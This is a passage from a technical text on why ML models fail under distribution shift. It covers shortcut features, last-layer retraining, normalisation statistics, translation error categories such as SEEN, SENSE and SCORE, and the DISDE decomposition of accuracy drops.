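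But the exponential is probably not the whole cause. Several other replacements for softmax, including a form of attention without an exponential, did no better when the slopes and intercepts came from a wider distribution. Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained language model with ordinary softmax attention, handled large numbers after fine-tuning on the same narrow range. It reads numbers as text, so a large number doesn't necessarily produce a long vector. The model still failed on sequences longer than those used in fine-tuning.

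### Shortcut features

Even where source examples are plentiful, several functions may fit them. The network can come to rely on a shortcut feature because that feature predicts the source labels best or is the easiest to learn.

D'Amour and colleagues call the first case a structural failure, as in a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have used information that is missing from the photograph, so the best possible source predictor has to use the ink. The hospital marker in the X-ray example works the same way, and more source data makes the problem worse. In about 13% of samples of 20 source images, using the lung finding gives fewer errors than using the marker by chance, but this almost never happens in samples of 1,000.

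The second case can occur even when another feature predicts the labels just as well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by stacking a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. They then tested the trained networks on images in which one half had been shuffled between images. Shuffling the digits reduced performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had essentially no effect, so the networks depended entirely on the digits. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces. In synthetic data, networks still preferred the simple feature when it allowed at most 95% accuracy and the complex features allowed 100%.

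A linear classifier shows how a shortcut gets ahead early in training. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1. The reliable feature has the value $u\,y$, where $u$ is its strength. The shortcut has strength $v$ and the same sign as the label in a share $r$ of source examples. Starting from zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label. That average is $u$ for the reliable feature and $v(2r-1)$ for the shortcut, so the shortcut's weight grows faster if

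$$v(2r-1) > u.$$

If the shortcut matches the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the reliable feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that the same kind of condition governs early learning in an idealised model of neural networks. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly, those examples contribute little to the loss, so training does little to increase the reliable feature's weight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found that a shortcut is easier to learn when it correlates more strongly with the label.

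Reliance on a shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, to score how similar two sentences are. Every version's scores correlated well with human scores, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version scored a sentence about someone in a particular profession, such as a doctor, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between the difference in these two scores and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

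Larger models still rely on misleading patterns. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 such patterns in questions about images and found that even the best of 15 large vision-language models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped with patterns absent from the fine-tuning data, but somewhat reduced overall performance. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) links shortcut associations in language models to confident false statements that persist as models grow.

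### Whether the network learned the reliable feature

A network that relies on a shortcut may never have learned the reliable feature, or it may have learned the feature but given it too little weight. In the second case, most of the network is usable and only the last layer needs to change.

The X-ray example shows what too little weight means. Let $m$ be +1 if the marker points to pneumonia and −1 if it points to healthy, and let $g$ be the same for the finding. The source network with the lowest cross-entropy gives pneumonia the log-odds

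$$2.20\,m + 1.39\,g,$$

where 2.20 is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$ and 1.39 is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$. The finding affects the network's confidence but can never outvote the marker. Now suppose one retrains these two weights on images in which the marker matches the label only half the time. The marker's weight drops to zero and the finding keeps its 1.39, so the target error falls from 50% to 20%. If the earlier layers had discarded the finding, no choice of last-layer weights could do better than 50%.

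Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran this test on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In 95% of the training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups, and the smallest has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst, because average accuracy can hide failures on rare groups.

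An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% in classifying birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training images never showed a bird on the wrong background. The networks could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds led them to the wrong answer.

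Kirichenko and colleagues then froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background is a useful cue on the source. On photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is the label and gender is the shortcut, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

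Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, asked whether specialised training produces better features. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, and a method that minimises the loss on the worst group gave 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, the two networks scored 91.1% and 90.0% respectively. The specialised method had mostly improved how the last layer weighted the features, and the features themselves were no better.

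These networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned much of their ability to recognise birds before the source training. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, trained a smaller network on Waterbirds from random weights. Last-layer retraining then raised minority-group accuracy only from 67.4% to 73.3%.

Chew and Wang blame a step that averages each feature map over all positions in the image. A map may respond to the bird in one place and the background in another, and averaging mixes the two signals before the last layer can separate them. They replaced this step with a learned weighting of positions. The replacement nearly eliminated the shortcut's influence on images made by stacking digits on photographs, but it raised accuracy on Waterbirds only from 73.3% to 74.6%, and none of the nine methods they compared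 exceeded 77%. So mixed signals seem to explain little of the shortfall on birds. A more likely reason is that the training set, at fewer than 5,000 images, is too small for learning good bird features from scratch.

Even a pretrained network can mix relevant and spurious features in the same neurons. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used a pretrained network on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared on the skin in nearly half the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94.3% to 77.7%. Some of the neurons with large weights after retraining responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there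 was one, so changing their last-layer weights could not remove the response to patches while keeping the response to lesions.

The retraining data matter as much as the features. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples in both the training set and the held-out set. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. This matches the X-ray example, where retraining on more source images would return the same weights, 2.20 and 1.39. The network may already contain the reliable feature, but identifying it takes labelled examples in which the shortcut fails.

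So a pretrained network that fails on the target may still have the reliable feature, though a network trained from scratch on a small dataset is more likely to lack it.

### Altered low-level statistics

A new camera or scanner can change the activations throughout a network without changing what the images show. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each channel of activations on a standard scale. (A channel is the output of one learned filter across the image.) During source training, the layer records the channel's mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and afterwards it turns every activation $z$ into

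$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}.$$

Normalising a channel with its source mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$ gives activations with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on source images. If the channel has mean $\mu_T$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$ on target images, its normalised activations there have mean $(\mu_T - \mu_S)/\sigma_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T/\sigma_S$. For example, if fog raises a channel's mean from 2 to 3 and lowers its standard deviation from 1 to 0.5, the normalised activations have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. If the next step keeps only positive values and the activations follow a bell curve, it keeps half the activations on clear images and 98% on foggy ones, so later layers receive inputs with a different distribution from the one they were trained on.

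Unlabelled target images are enough to correct the mean and standard deviation. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, tested this on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and compression artefacts. Re-estimating the statistics for each corruption raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 39.2% to 50.7%, with no change to its weights. With only $n = 8$ target images at a time, they blended the two sets of statistics:

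$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_S + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_T,$$

and likewise for the variance, where $N$ sets how much the source statistics count. That gave 48.6%. A ResNet-50 gets about 76% on clean images, so full re-estimation recovered a little under a third of the loss.

Schneider and colleagues also measured the distance between source and target statistics in each layer. The mismatch was largest in the early and late downsampling layers, which reduce the resolution of the representation. The distance averaged over layers correlated with the network's error. For a single kind of corruption, a straight line fitted to this relationship predicted accuracy to within one or two points on average. When a line fitted to one kind of corruption was applied to others in the same category, such as different types of blur, its predictions were off by about 5 to 15 points on average, typically with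 a systematic offset. The distance still correlated with error after re-estimation, so matching the means and variances had not removed all of the mismatch.

The benefit of re-estimation depends on how the network was trained. Schneider and colleagues tested larger networks, measuring corruption error on a scale where the older network AlexNet scores 100. Re-estimation lowered the error of a network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. It made almost no difference when the same architecture was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 to 51.6), and it raised the error of a larger network with the same pretraining from 45.7 to 47.3. Broad pretraining had probably already exposed these two networks to much of the variation.

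Re-estimation can also remove real information. If more patients have pneumonia in January, a channel that responds to pneumonia should have a higher mean. Subtracting the new mean removes that increase, so the method is safest when the class proportions have stayed the same.

### Changed label meaning

In the earlier example, a hospital broadened its definition of "complications" after training a prognosis model. Suppose 10% of patients have severe complications, 15% have minor ones and 75% have none. The old definition counts only severe complications, while the new one counts both. A network that learned the old definition perfectly makes no errors on the source but misclassifies 15% of patients on the target. More source data would not reduce this error, because every additional patient with minor complications is labeled "none".

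For two classes, this kind of error has a simple formula. Let $p_T(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ on the target and $q_T(x)$ its probability of belonging to the first class there. If both networks are as good as their domains allow, the excess target error is

$$R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T) = \sum_{x\,\in\,F} p_T(x)\,\big|2q_T(x) - 1\big|,$$

where $F$ is the set of inputs whose more likely label differs between the domains. For the hospital, $F$ contains the patients with minor complications, whose new label is certain, so the excess is $0.15 \times 1$. In the X-ray example, $F$ contains the images on which the two cues disagree. They make up half the target, with label probabilities of 80% and 20%, which gives $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, the excess found earlier.

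The remedy depends on why the label probabilities changed. In the census data, restoring the missing education column fixed the predictions for Maryland without any Maryland labels. Adding columns to the source data would not help with the hospital's new definition, because the old labels contain no information about it. Someone has to state the new definition or supply labels that follow it.

### What a comparison with a target network should show

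Each mechanism predicts a different pattern of disagreement between $f_S$ and a well-trained $f_T$.

| Mechanism | Where the networks disagree on the target | What should bring $f_S$ closer to $f_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | On inputs outside the source range | Training examples from that range |
| Shortcut feature | On inputs where the shortcut and the reliable feature conflict | Removing the shortcut from the input, or retraining the last layer if the reliable feature is present |
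| Altered low-level statistics | On many kinds of input, more often where the corruption is stronger | Re-estimating means and variances on unlabelled target images |
| Changed label meaning | On inputs whose usual label has changed | Labels that follow the new meaning |

Training several source networks with different seeds helps to separate some of these cases. If the cause is missing coverage, the networks should often disagree with one another on target inputs, as well as with $f_T$. They should all make the same errors if the label's meaning has changed, or if they rely on a shortcut that is the best predictor on the source, such as the hospital marker. If a shortcut is only one of several equally good predictors, reliance on it may vary with the seed, as it did with BERT.

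Last-layer retraining can't distinguish a shortcut from a changed label, because retraining on new target labels may fix either. Testing $f_T$ on the source is more informative. In the X-ray example, the target network relies on the finding and has 20% error on both domains. In the hospital example, it makes no errors on the target but misclassifies 15% of source patients under the old definition. This test works only if the target network has not learned its own shortcut, which would also fail on the source.

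The mechanisms can also occur together. A new scanner may both alter the image statistics and remove the hospital marker. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics would then close only part of the gap between the networks, and the remaining disagreements should be mostly on images where the old marker would have determined the answer.

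## Kinds of error in a new domain: unseen words, new meanings and wrong choices in translation

Researchers can tell such causes apart unusually directly in machine translation, because older systems stored what they had learned in a table that people could read. For any mistranslated word, a researcher could check whether the word had appeared in the training data, and whether it had appeared with the right translation. *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains* (Irvine, Morgan and colleagues, 2013) did this for a French–English system trained on 8.1 million sentence pairs from Canadian parliamentary debates and applied to medical texts, scientific abstracts, news and film subtitles.

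Translation researchers often call the two languages "source" and "target". Here, French is the input language, English is the output language, and the parliamentary debates are the source domain.

The system was phrase-based. Training such a system produces a phrase table, which lists French words and short phrases with their possible English translations and a set of scores for each pair. To translate a sentence, the system divides it into words and phrases from the table and combines the scores of their translations with those of a language model, which estimates how likely the resulting English is. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the system uses beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial translations at each step.

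### Four ways to get a word wrong

In a medical text, "mode et voie(s) d'administration" means "method and route(s) of administration". The system trained on parliamentary text translated it as "fashion and voie(s) of directors". Irvine and colleagues place each of the three mistakes in a different category.

A SEEN error occurs when the input word never appeared in training. For example, the system copied "voie(s)" into the English because it had no entry for it. The debates contain "voie" but not the form with the bracketed plural.

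In a SENSE error, the word appeared in training, but never with the translation needed in the new domain. For example, "mode" appeared in the training data but was never translated as "method". A "sense" is a particular English translation, so even a grammatical variant counts. The word "jonctions" appeared only once, translated as "junction", so "junctions" was a new sense.

In a SCORE error, the system has learned the right translation but scores another one higher. For example, its training data included "administration" translated as "administration", but "directors" had a higher probability.

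The last category, SEARCH, covers cases where beam search discards the right translation. To see how common this is, Irvine and colleagues widened the beam and measured BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a human reference translation. BLEU combines the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and it penalises output that is too short. Widening the beam from 10 to 200 raised BLEU by about one point in every domain, and widening it further to 1,000 did not raise it again. They used a beam of 200 from then on and ignored SEARCH errors.

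### Labelling each word

The first of their two methods, WADE (Word Alignment Driven Evaluation), counts errors word by word. An alignment program links each French word in a test sentence to the words that translate it in the reference. The translation system itself records which French words produced which words of its output. WADE then goes through the links between French and reference words:

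1. If the system also translated the French word with the reference word, the link is correct.
2. If not, and the French word is missing from the phrase table, it is a SEEN error.
3. If the table has the French word but not with this translation, it is a SENSE error.
4. Otherwise it is a SCORE error.

The reference translates "mode" as "method", but the output translates it as "fashion". The table contains "mode" but doesn't pair it with "method", so the label is SENSE. An unknown word that the system rightly copies, such as a name, counts as correct.

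Irvine and colleagues labelled the output of the parliamentary system and a mixed system. The mixed system's phrase table is a weighted average of the parliamentary table and one trained on the new domain. Each cell below gives the percentage of links for the parliamentary system, then for the mixed one.

| Domain | Correct | SEEN | SENSE | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 55.97 → 62.60 | 9.28 → 4.01 | 16.16 → 13.76 | 18.59 → 19.63 |
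| Science | 56.20 → 61.50 | 10.22 → 5.63 | 13.58 → 13.11 | 20.00 → 19.77 |
| Subtitles | 55.76 → 59.58 | 5.25 → 1.67 | 13.93 → 9.71 | 25.06 → 29.04 |
| News | 57.42 → 57.77 | 5.73 → 5.38 | 11.02 → 11.13 | 25.84 → 25.72 |

These error rates overstate the effect of the new domain, because even on new parliamentary text the same system got only 67.64% of links right. WADE requires an exact match, so it counts a valid synonym as an error. On medical text, 44% of the links are wrong, but accuracy is only about 12 points lower than on parliamentary text. On news, accuracy drops by 10 points, and the mixed system recovers almost none of that. Either news is harder to match word for word, or the 136,000 sentence pairs of news were too few to help.

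Errors in the automatic alignment could also distort the counts. When a French speaker corrected the alignments for 955 medical sentences, the number of errors fell, but the wrong labels seemed randomly spread over the categories.

### Moving phrases between systems

The second method, TETRA (Table Enhancement for Translation Analysis), estimates how much each kind of error harms the translation as a whole, which WADE doesn't show. It copies parts of the mixed system into the parliamentary one and measures the gain in BLEU. This is an early example of comparing two systems by transplanting parts.

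Irvine and colleagues tested the effect of missing words by copying every phrase pair whose French side contains a word absent from the parliamentary debates. For missing senses, they copied the pairs whose French side was already in the parliamentary table but whose English side was not listed as its translation. To test the scores, they kept only the phrase pairs found in both tables, then compared a system using the old scores with one using the mixed system's scores.

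| Domain | Parliamentary system | With new words | With new senses | Shared phrases, old → new scores | Mixed system | New-domain data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28.69 | 31.02 | 30.59 | 28.89 → 30.21 | 36.60 | 34.63 |
| Science | 26.13 | 27.72 | 27.29 | 26.09 → 28.68 | 32.23 | 30.72 |
| Subtitles | 15.10 | 15.96 | 16.41 | 14.99 → 16.25 | 18.49 | 18.51 |
| News | 22.81 | 23.87 | 23.95 | 23.72 → 23.86 | 24.15 | 21.70 |

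(The first figure for news is probably a misprint for 23.81, since the paper gives the gains from new words and new senses as 0% and 1%.)

Very small transplants had large effects. Adding the new senses enlarged the phrase table for medical text by only 0.15% but raised BLEU by 1.9 points. The three separate gains on medical text (2.33, 1.90 and 1.32) add up to 5.55 of the 7.91 points between the parliamentary and the mixed system. Some of the remainder may come from interactions between the changes, and some from new phrases made up entirely of familiar words, which none of the three tests includes. For subtitles, the separate gains add up to almost exactly the difference between the two systems.

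The system trained only on new-domain data is the closest thing here to $f_T$ trained from scratch. It beats the parliamentary system by almost 6 points on medical text but does worse on news, so a target system trained on too little data would again give a negative excess error. The parliamentary system isn't a pure $f_S$, because it had an English language model from the new domain and a few thousand translated sentences for tuning. TETRA therefore isolates the part of the problem that lies in the translation tables.

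### Why better scores can come with more SCORE errors

TETRA shows that new scores improve medical translation, while WADE counts more SCORE errors in the mixed system than in the parliamentary one. Following individual links from one system to the other resolves this apparent conflict. The table does this for medical text, in percent of all links, with correctly copied words included under "correct".

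| Parliamentary system | Mixed: correct | Mixed: SEEN | Mixed: SENSE | Mixed: SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 52.7 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| SEEN | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| SENSE | 2.3 | 0 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| SCORE | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

The new scores corrected 5.3% of links and introduced errors in 3.2%, a net improvement. But another 3.1% of links changed from SEEN or SENSE errors to SCORE errors. TETRA leaves these out because its score test uses only phrases found in both tables.

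The table also shows that adding a missing word often fails to fix its translation. In 5.3% of links, the French word was unknown to the parliamentary system but known to the mixed one. Fewer than half of these links became correct. Most of the others became SENSE errors, because the medical data contained the word but not the translation the sentence needed.

A missing sense is hard to repair for a different reason: a system can learn the sense and still not choose it. *SenseSpotting* (Carpuat, Daumé and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the French word "rapport", which means "report" in the parliamentary debates but can also mean "ratio" in medical and scientific text. In the medical text, "report" is still about twice as common. A system that learns "ratio" with exactly the right frequency but ignores the surrounding words will still choose "report" every time, so the third of occurrences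 that need "ratio" change from SENSE errors to SCORE errors.

In science, "ratio" is 12 times as common as "report". But when the scientific table is averaged with the parliamentary table, where "ratio" has probability zero, "ratio" gets the higher probability only if the scientific table has a weight above 54%. Real phrase-based systems use some context, through longer phrases and the language model. Yet of the errors that stopped being SENSE errors, only about half became correct across the medical and science domains, and about one in eight did in subtitles.

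Irvine and colleagues also tried training only on the new-domain data and the parliamentary sentences most similar to it. SCORE errors fell by around 2 points compared with the mixed system, but SEEN and SENSE errors each rose by 1 or 2. Leaving out dissimilar sentences removes competing translations but also vocabulary.

### Spotting new senses

Unseen words are easy to find in a new domain because they are missing from the translation table, but a known word with a new meaning looks like any other known word. Carpuat and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict whether each occurrence of a known French word needs a translation absent from the parliamentary data. They took the correct answers from aligned translations and tested the classifier only on words that were not in its training data. Among the words they selected as likely to be ambiguous, 52% of occurrences had a new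 sense in medical text, 24% in scientific text and 43% in subtitles.

Some of the classifier's clues came from French text alone, such as a change in a word's frequency or in its usual neighbours. Another clue came from a model that chooses among the known translations. If the model spreads its probability evenly over them, perhaps none fits. With all the clues, the classifier's AUC was 0.80 for medical text, 0.74 for science and 0.69 for subtitles.

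Unlabelled target data help here because a word with a new meaning tends to have new neighbouring words, although such data cannot in general reveal a conditional shift. The classifier still needed labelled examples to learn which changes matter. When those examples came only from the other two new domains, the AUC was 0.72 for medical text, 0.74 for science and 0.60 for subtitles.

The method works worst on rare words. When Carpuat and colleagues weighted every word equally, regardless of its frequency, the classifier scored lower than a rule that always answers "new sense". The score combined how many of the new senses each method found with how often its "new sense" answers were right. Rare words gain new senses more often than common ones and give the classifier less evidence.

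### Error categories and kinds of shift

SEEN errors are covariate shift with missing coverage, since the new domain contains inputs that the training data lack. Whether SENSE errors are conditional or covariate shift depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the word "rapport" alone, the shift is conditional, because the word's translation probabilities have changed. But a parliamentary translator given a whole sentence about the ratio of two doses would probably also have written "ratio", so if the input is the sentence, the shift is covariate: the sentence had never come up in the training data. The same ambiguity arose with the missing education column in the census data.

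SCORE errors resemble label shift if one treats the intended meaning as the label. The meanings "report" and "ratio" occur in different proportions in the two domains, while the typical context of each may stay the same. However, SCORE errors also occur without any shift. They were the largest category even on parliamentary text, so finding many of them in a new domain does not by itself show that the domain caused them. SEARCH errors come from the translation procedure and do not correspond to any shift in the data.

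Three of the four categories have counterparts in classifiers. The transformers that failed on large numbers made something like a SEEN error. The hospital's broader definition of "complications" causes the equivalent of SENSE errors, because patients with minor complications never had that label in training. The X-ray network makes the equivalent of a SCORE error when the marker outweighs a correct finding. SEARCH errors have no counterpart, because a classifier computes a score for every class.

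Assigning a classifier's errors to these categories is much harder, though. Hardly any two X-rays are identical, so nearly every input is literally unseen. One first has to decide which image features correspond to words.

### Neural translation without a phrase table

A neural translation system computes a probability for each possible next word from the whole input sentence and the output so far, and it has no table to inspect. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared early neural systems with phrase-based ones, and its results show where the four categories no longer apply.

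Neural systems usually split rare words into smaller pieces, so a new word usually contains some pieces the system has seen before. In German–English translation, the neural system translated 60.1% of unseen words correctly, compared with 53.2% for the phrase-based system. But the neural system's mistakes were harder to notice. For the unseen verb "einkesselte", meaning "closed in on", the phrase-based system left the German word in place, while the neural system wrote that the police "stabbed" someone.

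Some errors fit none of the categories. For example, a neural system trained on software texts translated the German for "Look around you" as "Switches to paused". WADE can't classify this error because it assumes that each wrong output word is an attempt to translate some input word, and here the whole output is unrelated to the input. The SEARCH category also means something different for neural systems. Very wide beams made their translations worse, so keeping more candidates can lead the system away from a good translation.

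In *Curriculum Learning for Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, Zhang, Shapiro and colleagues (2019) adapted the categories by looking up words in the aligned training data instead of a phrase table. For German–English translation of TED talks, most errors were SCORE errors, while SEEN and SENSE errors were relatively rare. The training data included 28 million general sentence pairs, so few words or translations could have been missing.

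A lookup in the training data shows only what a network could have learned. *Domain adapted machine translation* (Saunders and DeNeefe, 2024) studies how networks lose general translation quality when they continue training on a new domain, and links the amount and type of loss to the output vocabulary that the new data cover. A network can therefore lose access to a translation that was in its old data. The adapted method would label both a forgotten translation and an outranked one as SCORE. TETRA's technique of copying a single word's entry also can't be used between networks, which is one reason to test larger parts by freezing them.

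### Domain errors in current systems

Large language models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Salute the Classic* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, to translate German text from one domain and then testing it on others. A model trained on software texts translated "Folienverpackung", the foil packaging of a medical product, as "slide pack". One trained on medical text translated a reference to a crime scene as "the scene of the accident". The larger of two versions did better overall but still had a large performance gap between domains.

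Researchers usually can't check whether a commercial model's training data included a given word, but they can use the word's frequency in a large collection of texts as a stand-in. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated two works by the ancient Greek physician Galen, and specialists rated the translations from 0 to 100. Translations of a theoretical work averaged 95.2, and those of a book of drug recipes averaged 79.9. Terminology accounted for 74.7% of the errors in the recipes and 43.5% of those in the theoretical work.

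Most of that gap came from two of the ten recipe passages, in which over 40% of the distinct words were rare or absent in a 10-million-word collection of Greek. Without them, the recipes averaged 91.4. The correlation between rare words and quality was −0.97 over all ten passages but −0.71 without these two, which weakens the evidence for a steady decline. Only the theoretical work already had published English translations, which the models may have seen, but this doesn't explain why failures within the recipes clustered around minerals and plants, including many with well-established English names. These errors resemble SEEN errors, except that the words are rarely seen rather than never seen.

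Users can now supply a missing translation in the prompt, which is a simple version of TETRA's transplant. In *TermJudge* (2026), four open models translated English research papers and talks on language technology into French. Adding the relevant glossary entries lowered the share of wrong terms from 11.7% to 8.4% in the papers and from 18.6% to 9.3% in the talks.

As with "rapport", a model given a new translation for a word may still use the old one. Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, told nine models, including GPT-5.5, that familiar Chinese words had new meanings, for example that the word for "programmer" meant "apple". The models used the new meaning alone in 75% of translations. They did so less often for common words (71%) than for rare ones (79%), and less often when the sentence suited the old meaning (64%) than when it suited the new one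 (86%). Even when told to ignore the new definition, they used it 60% of the time. A wrong glossary entry can therefore easily cause translation errors.

WADE's exact matching is still a weakness when measuring such errors. In the research papers translated without a glossary, *TermJudge* classed 11.6% of terms as justified departures from the expected translation, almost as many as it classed as wrong. A method that counts every departure as an error would therefore roughly double the apparent error rate for these terms. The judge was a language model and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

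Learned quality measures avoid exact matching, but they can also become less reliable in a new domain. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (2024) shows that when measures are trained on human ratings, their scores match human judgments substantially less well on biomedical text, which was absent from their training. In the Galen study, the specialists gave GPT-5's translation of one recipe passage 0 out of 100. COMET, a widely used learned measure, gave it 73.3, and its average for the theoretical work was about 80.

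## Attributing a performance drop to changes in the data

TETRA kept the test text fixed and changed one part of the translation system at a time. An analyst can instead keep the source network fixed and change one part of the data at a time. If the error rises when only the mix of inputs changes, reweighting the source data or collecting more of it may help. If it rises when the same inputs get different labels, the old labels are part of the problem. Analysts have data only from the two real domains, so they simulate the steps in between, usually by weighting some examples more than others.

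### Three parts of a drop

Let $e_S(x)$ be the source network's expected loss on an input $x$ when the label follows the source probabilities, and let $e_T(x)$ be its expected loss on the same input when the label follows the target probabilities. Averaging $e_S$ over source inputs gives $R_S(f_S)$, and averaging $e_T$ over target inputs gives $R_T(f_S)$.

The difference $e_T(x) - e_S(x)$ measures the effect of changed labels on one input. But labelled examples reveal $e_S(x)$ only for inputs that occur in the source, and $e_T(x)$ only for inputs that occur in the target. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two on inputs common to both domains. Their method, DISDE (short for distribution shift decomposition), defines a shared distribution

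$$p_C(x) \;\propto\; \frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)},$$

which is high where an input is common in both domains and zero where either domain lacks it. Adding and subtracting averages over this distribution splits the performance drop into three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
R_T(f_S)-R_S(f_S) \;=\;& \big(\mathbb{E}_C[e_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[e_S]\big) && \text{(hard inputs)}\\
&+\;\mathbb{E}_C[e_T-e_S] && \text{(labels)}\\
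&+\;\big(\mathbb{E}_T[e_T]-\mathbb{E}_C[e_T]\big) && \text{(new inputs)}
\end{aligned}$$

The subscript on each average gives the distribution of the inputs. The hard-input term is large if the target has more of the inputs on which the network already did badly in the source. The label term is large if the network does worse on the same inputs because their label probabilities have changed. The new-input term is large if the network does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Any of the three terms can be negative.

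Nobody has a sample from $p_C$, but a domain classifier can supply the weights that imitate one. Dividing $p_C$ by $p_S$ leaves $p_T/(p_S+p_T)$, up to a constant. That is the probability that an input came from the target, if one draws equally often from both domains. So one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and weights each source example by its estimated probability of being a target example. Each target example gets its probability of being a source example. An input that clearly belongs to its own domain then counts for almost nothing. The weighted average loss of $f_S$ on source examples estimates $\mathbb{E}_C[e_S]$, and the weighted average on target examples estimates $\mathbb{E}_C[e_T]$. (If the two samples differ in size, one first corrects the classifier's probabilities for that.)

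In the X-ray example, the domain classifier only needs to check whether the marker and the finding agree. The source network follows the marker.

| Cues | Share of source | Share of target | Probability of being a target image | Share of shared distribution | Error with source labels | Error with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 74% | 50% | 40% | 64% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Disagree | 26% | 50% | 66% | 36% | 30.8% | 80% |

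The network's error is 10% on the source. On the shared distribution it is 12.9% with source labels and 41.9% with target labels, and on the target it is 50%. Of the 40-point drop in accuracy, about 2.9 points come from hard inputs, 28.9 from changed labels and 8.1 from new inputs. Most of the drop comes from the changed link between cues and diagnosis, which matches how the example was built.

A large label term does not guarantee that new labels would reduce the error. In the blurring scanner example, the excess target error is zero, yet DISDE assigns 26 of the 30 points to labels because both cues have become less reliable.

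### Tests on census data and satellite images

Cai and colleagues first tested DISDE on shifts they had created themselves, so they knew what result to expect. The accuracy of the employment model without the education column fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 0.8 points of this loss to hard inputs, 1.4 to new inputs and 6.3 to labels, which is the term a missing variable should affect. The standard errors were about 1 point or less.

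Another model was trained only on people aged 25 or younger and then applied to the general population. This time DISDE attributed 17.2 points of the drop to new inputs and almost nothing to the other two terms. Training on more people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%.

In a milder version, young people were overrepresented in the training data. DISDE attributed 2.0 points of the drop to hard inputs, 0.3 to labels and 5.2 to new inputs. Reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the large new-input term would suggest collecting new data. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between hard and new inputs can be somewhat arbitrary, and the tests support it less well than DISDE's distinction between inputs and labels.

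DISDE can also use a network's representation in place of the input. Cai and colleagues did this to find out why domain-adversarial training had not helped classify land use in satellite images. This training method makes source and target representations hard to tell apart. The source images were taken before 2013 and the target images in 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. For each network, a simple domain classifier took the representation just before the last layer as its input.

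| Training | Hard inputs | Labels | New inputs | Total drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Domain-adversarial | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

Adversarial training cut the two input terms from 7.4 points to 1.7, as intended, but the label term rose by 5.3 points, which cancelled nearly all of the gain. The same representation now corresponded to different labels in the two periods. Johansson and colleagues had constructed this failure with points in a square, and here it occurred with real images.

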